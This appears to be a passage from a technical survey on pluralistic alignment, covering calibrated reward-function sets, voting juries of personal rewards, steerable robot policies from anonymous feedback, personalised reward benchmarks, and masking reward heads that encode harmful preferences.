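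### Rewards that reproduce how opinion is divided

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a weighted set of reward functions whose disagreements match those of the population. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first output equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is the squared difference between that weight and that share, averaged over pairs.

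If the types in the table always chose the output they scored higher, they would split 70–30 on every pair. A single reward function that ranks the outputs A-B-C would have an error of 0.3² = 0.09. Adding a second function that ranks them C-B-A, and weighting the first 0.7 and the second 0.3, would reduce the error to zero.

A few reward functions are enough, however large the population. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers the first output in a pair, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions therefore keep the expected squared error to at most 0.01, a typical miss of ten percentage points. This proves that a small set exists, but finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard even for a single prompt.

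Halpern and colleagues use an approximate method instead. They train the first reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each output, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. The method needs several annotators per pair but doesn't need to know who they are. They built sets of up to eight models from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Three of the datasets had human annotators, and PersonalLLM had simulated ones. Two to four models were enough to get below the lowest error any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

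This comparison assigns a single function's whole vote to one output, so the function can't represent a 70–30 split, but a Bradley–Terry model that reports probabilities can. Fitted to the example, such a model would predict 64%, 64% and 76% for the three pairs, with an error of about 0.004 instead of 0.09. The advantage of a calibrated set is that each function can be used to train a separate language model with a consistent point of view. A system can then show users all the models' answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

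A set of rewards can match how people split on every pair of outputs without representing their first choices. Every pair splits evenly if half the population ranks the outputs A-B-C and half C-B-A, but also if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. A set learned from pairs could therefore match either population. Sampling a reward and choosing its top output would return A or C if the set matches the first population, and B or C if it matches the second.

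### A jury of personal rewards

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), by Rachel Freedman, describes a system that combines personal rewards by voting. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The jurors' rewards don't need a common scale, because multiplying a juror's reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves that juror's ranking unchanged.

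The choice of voting rule matters because language models often write nearly identical answers. Suppose 40% of jurors favour one answer, while the other 60% split evenly between two versions of a second answer. Under plurality voting, the first answer wins with 40%. Instant-runoff voting eliminates one version of the second answer and transfers its votes to the other, which wins with 60%. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting as the main rule for this reason.

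The experiment simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set six basis functions by hand, one for each moral concern in a psychological questionnaire, such as care, authority and purity. Freedman also specified how much each century's annotators valued these concerns. The fitted rewards ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the true rewards. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

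When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, this happened on only one of three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often elected the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts pairwise majority wins, most often elected the 20th-century jury's favourite. The voting rule can therefore decide the outcome, but the simulation used hand-written values and only three questions, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice.

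Freedman also bounds how far a jury can lag behind changing values. If the system keeps jurors from the last ω periods and the population's values move by at most δ per period, old jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. With five periods and a drift of 0.1 per period, this limit is 0.2. Errors in the jurors' fitted weights and the jury's limited size add further error. With six basis functions, halving the guaranteed limit on sampling error takes more than 32 times as many jurors.

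### Learning robot behaviour from anonymous comparisons

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) introduces P3L, a method that trains a policy (a rule for selecting actions) for each user rather than only predicting their choices. P3L applies the idea behind decomposed reward models to simulated control tasks. It has no pretrained backbone to supply features, so it first learns to represent each recorded movement as a vector. It keeps every principal component in both directions so that it can represent users with opposite tastes. It then uses a new user's comparisons to set the weights and trains a policy on the resulting reward with reinforcement learning.

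The weights come from HyRe's formula, but with the average loss instead of the total, so more answers make the weights more reliable without concentrating them on one direction.

In the kitchen tasks, a simulated robot arm could do two, three or four things, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle, and each simulated user wanted one of them. The table gives pairwise accuracy and the share of attempts in which the robot did what the user wanted, both in percent.

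| Method | Two options: accuracy | Success | Three options: accuracy | Success | Four options: accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 50.0 | 27 | 53.2 | 18 | 55.3 | 0 |
| VPL, with identifiers | 50.4 | 36 | 51.4 | 13 | 51.7 | 10 |
| P3L, anonymous | 90.4 | 33 | 82.7 | 24 | 72.2 | 5 |
| P3L, with identifiers | 100.0 | 83 | 84.1 | 80 | 78.4 | 66 |

In the kitchen task with two options, anonymous P3L was 40 points more accurate than VPL, but its robot succeeded slightly less often. With three options, P3L with and without identifiers differed by 1.5 points in accuracy and 56 points in success rate. On an easier task, in which an arm reached for one of four targets, both versions of P3L had higher accuracy and better behaviour than VPL. Anonymous comparisons can therefore produce useful policies, but in the kitchen the identifiers affected success far more than the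 difference in accuracy would suggest.

### Does higher accuracy lead to better outputs?

Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas choosing an output depends mainly on which one scores highest. Suppose a reward model always ranks the worst of sixteen answers first and orders the other fifteen correctly. It gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, yet best-of-16 sampling always returns the worst answer. A model that always ranks the best answer first and the rest at random has an accuracy of about 56%, but sampling with it always returns the best answer. Reinforcement learning also changes the outputs during training, so they may stop resembling those used to measure accuracy.

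Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested this link for personal preferences. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer to satisfy the list and a "rejected" answer to avoid it. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality, though the rejected answers scored somewhat lower. On the users' criteria, the chosen answers scored about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

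The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% on its best subject area. When given the list of criteria, it scored 98% to 99%. The models in the main comparison did not receive the user's history, so the 75.9% mostly reflects how much personal criteria overlap with what people generally want. PAL scored only 49% to 51% with an eight-billion-parameter backbone, but Ma and colleagues had to replace PAL's fitted user weights with a network that predicts them from text, because each user had only one question.

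They used each of six general, non-personalised reward models to guide a small language model, and a larger model then judged the answers against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For Ryan and colleagues' earlier PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

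Ma and colleagues tested only six reward models, too few to support their conclusion that their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a language model. If there were no relationship, rank correlations for six models would typically vary by about 0.45 either side of zero. The most accurate model produced the best answers, but the least accurate came second with both methods. The paper's narrow confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about each model's accuracy, but not the uncertainty from comparing only six models.

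In the raw scores, training on a reward was riskier than using it to select outputs. The small language model began with an average score of 0.14. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. Reinforcement learning gave scores from 0.08 to 0.33, and with two of the six reward models the answers became worse than before training. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so ordinary training, which includes one, might do less damage.

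Unlike PReF's small trial, none of these tests asked people to judge outputs tailored to them. Personal weights are also unlikely to improve outputs when they add nothing to a shared direction, as on Community Alignment.

### When a head learns a harmful preference

A reward head can be accurate because it has learned a preference that a developer should not satisfy, such as a liking for answers that insult a minority. Suppose 5% of users have this preference. Giving each user a separate output would give these users the insulting answers, and sampling in proportion to the types would produce such answers for one request in twenty, whoever asked. With averaging, other users' preferences would usually outweigh this one. Max-min, though meant to protect minorities, could let this type block good answers by scoring them very low.

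Halpern and colleagues propose removing outliers from a calibrated set of reward functions. They measure how often each function disagrees with a random annotator, and compare this with the lowest disagreement any function could achieve. They prove that removing extreme outliers raises the calibration error by a limited amount. But the guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the average majority on a pair is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time. If an outlier must disagree at least three times as often, the threshold is above 100%, which no function can reach. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, because how common a taste is doesn't show whether it is harmful.

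Shen and colleagues propose auditing MiCRo's heads and masking any that encode harmful preferences. An audit could measure how often each head scores a harmful answer above a safe one, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did for whole reward models. Masking sets a head's weight to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. If three heads have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the third changes the first two weights to 0.625 and 0.375.

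Masking a head is much simpler than retraining a model, but it works best if that head contains the harmful preference and little else. Heads often overlap, so a near-copy may remain after the first is masked. If weights can be negative, the remaining heads may also reproduce the masked one when combined. For example, if the masked head's scores equal head 1's minus head 2's, weights of 1 and −1 on those two heads recover its scores exactly. Masking can also remove harmless preferences that the same head represents. After masking, a developer would therefore need to repeat the audit on both the combined rewards and the outputs they select.
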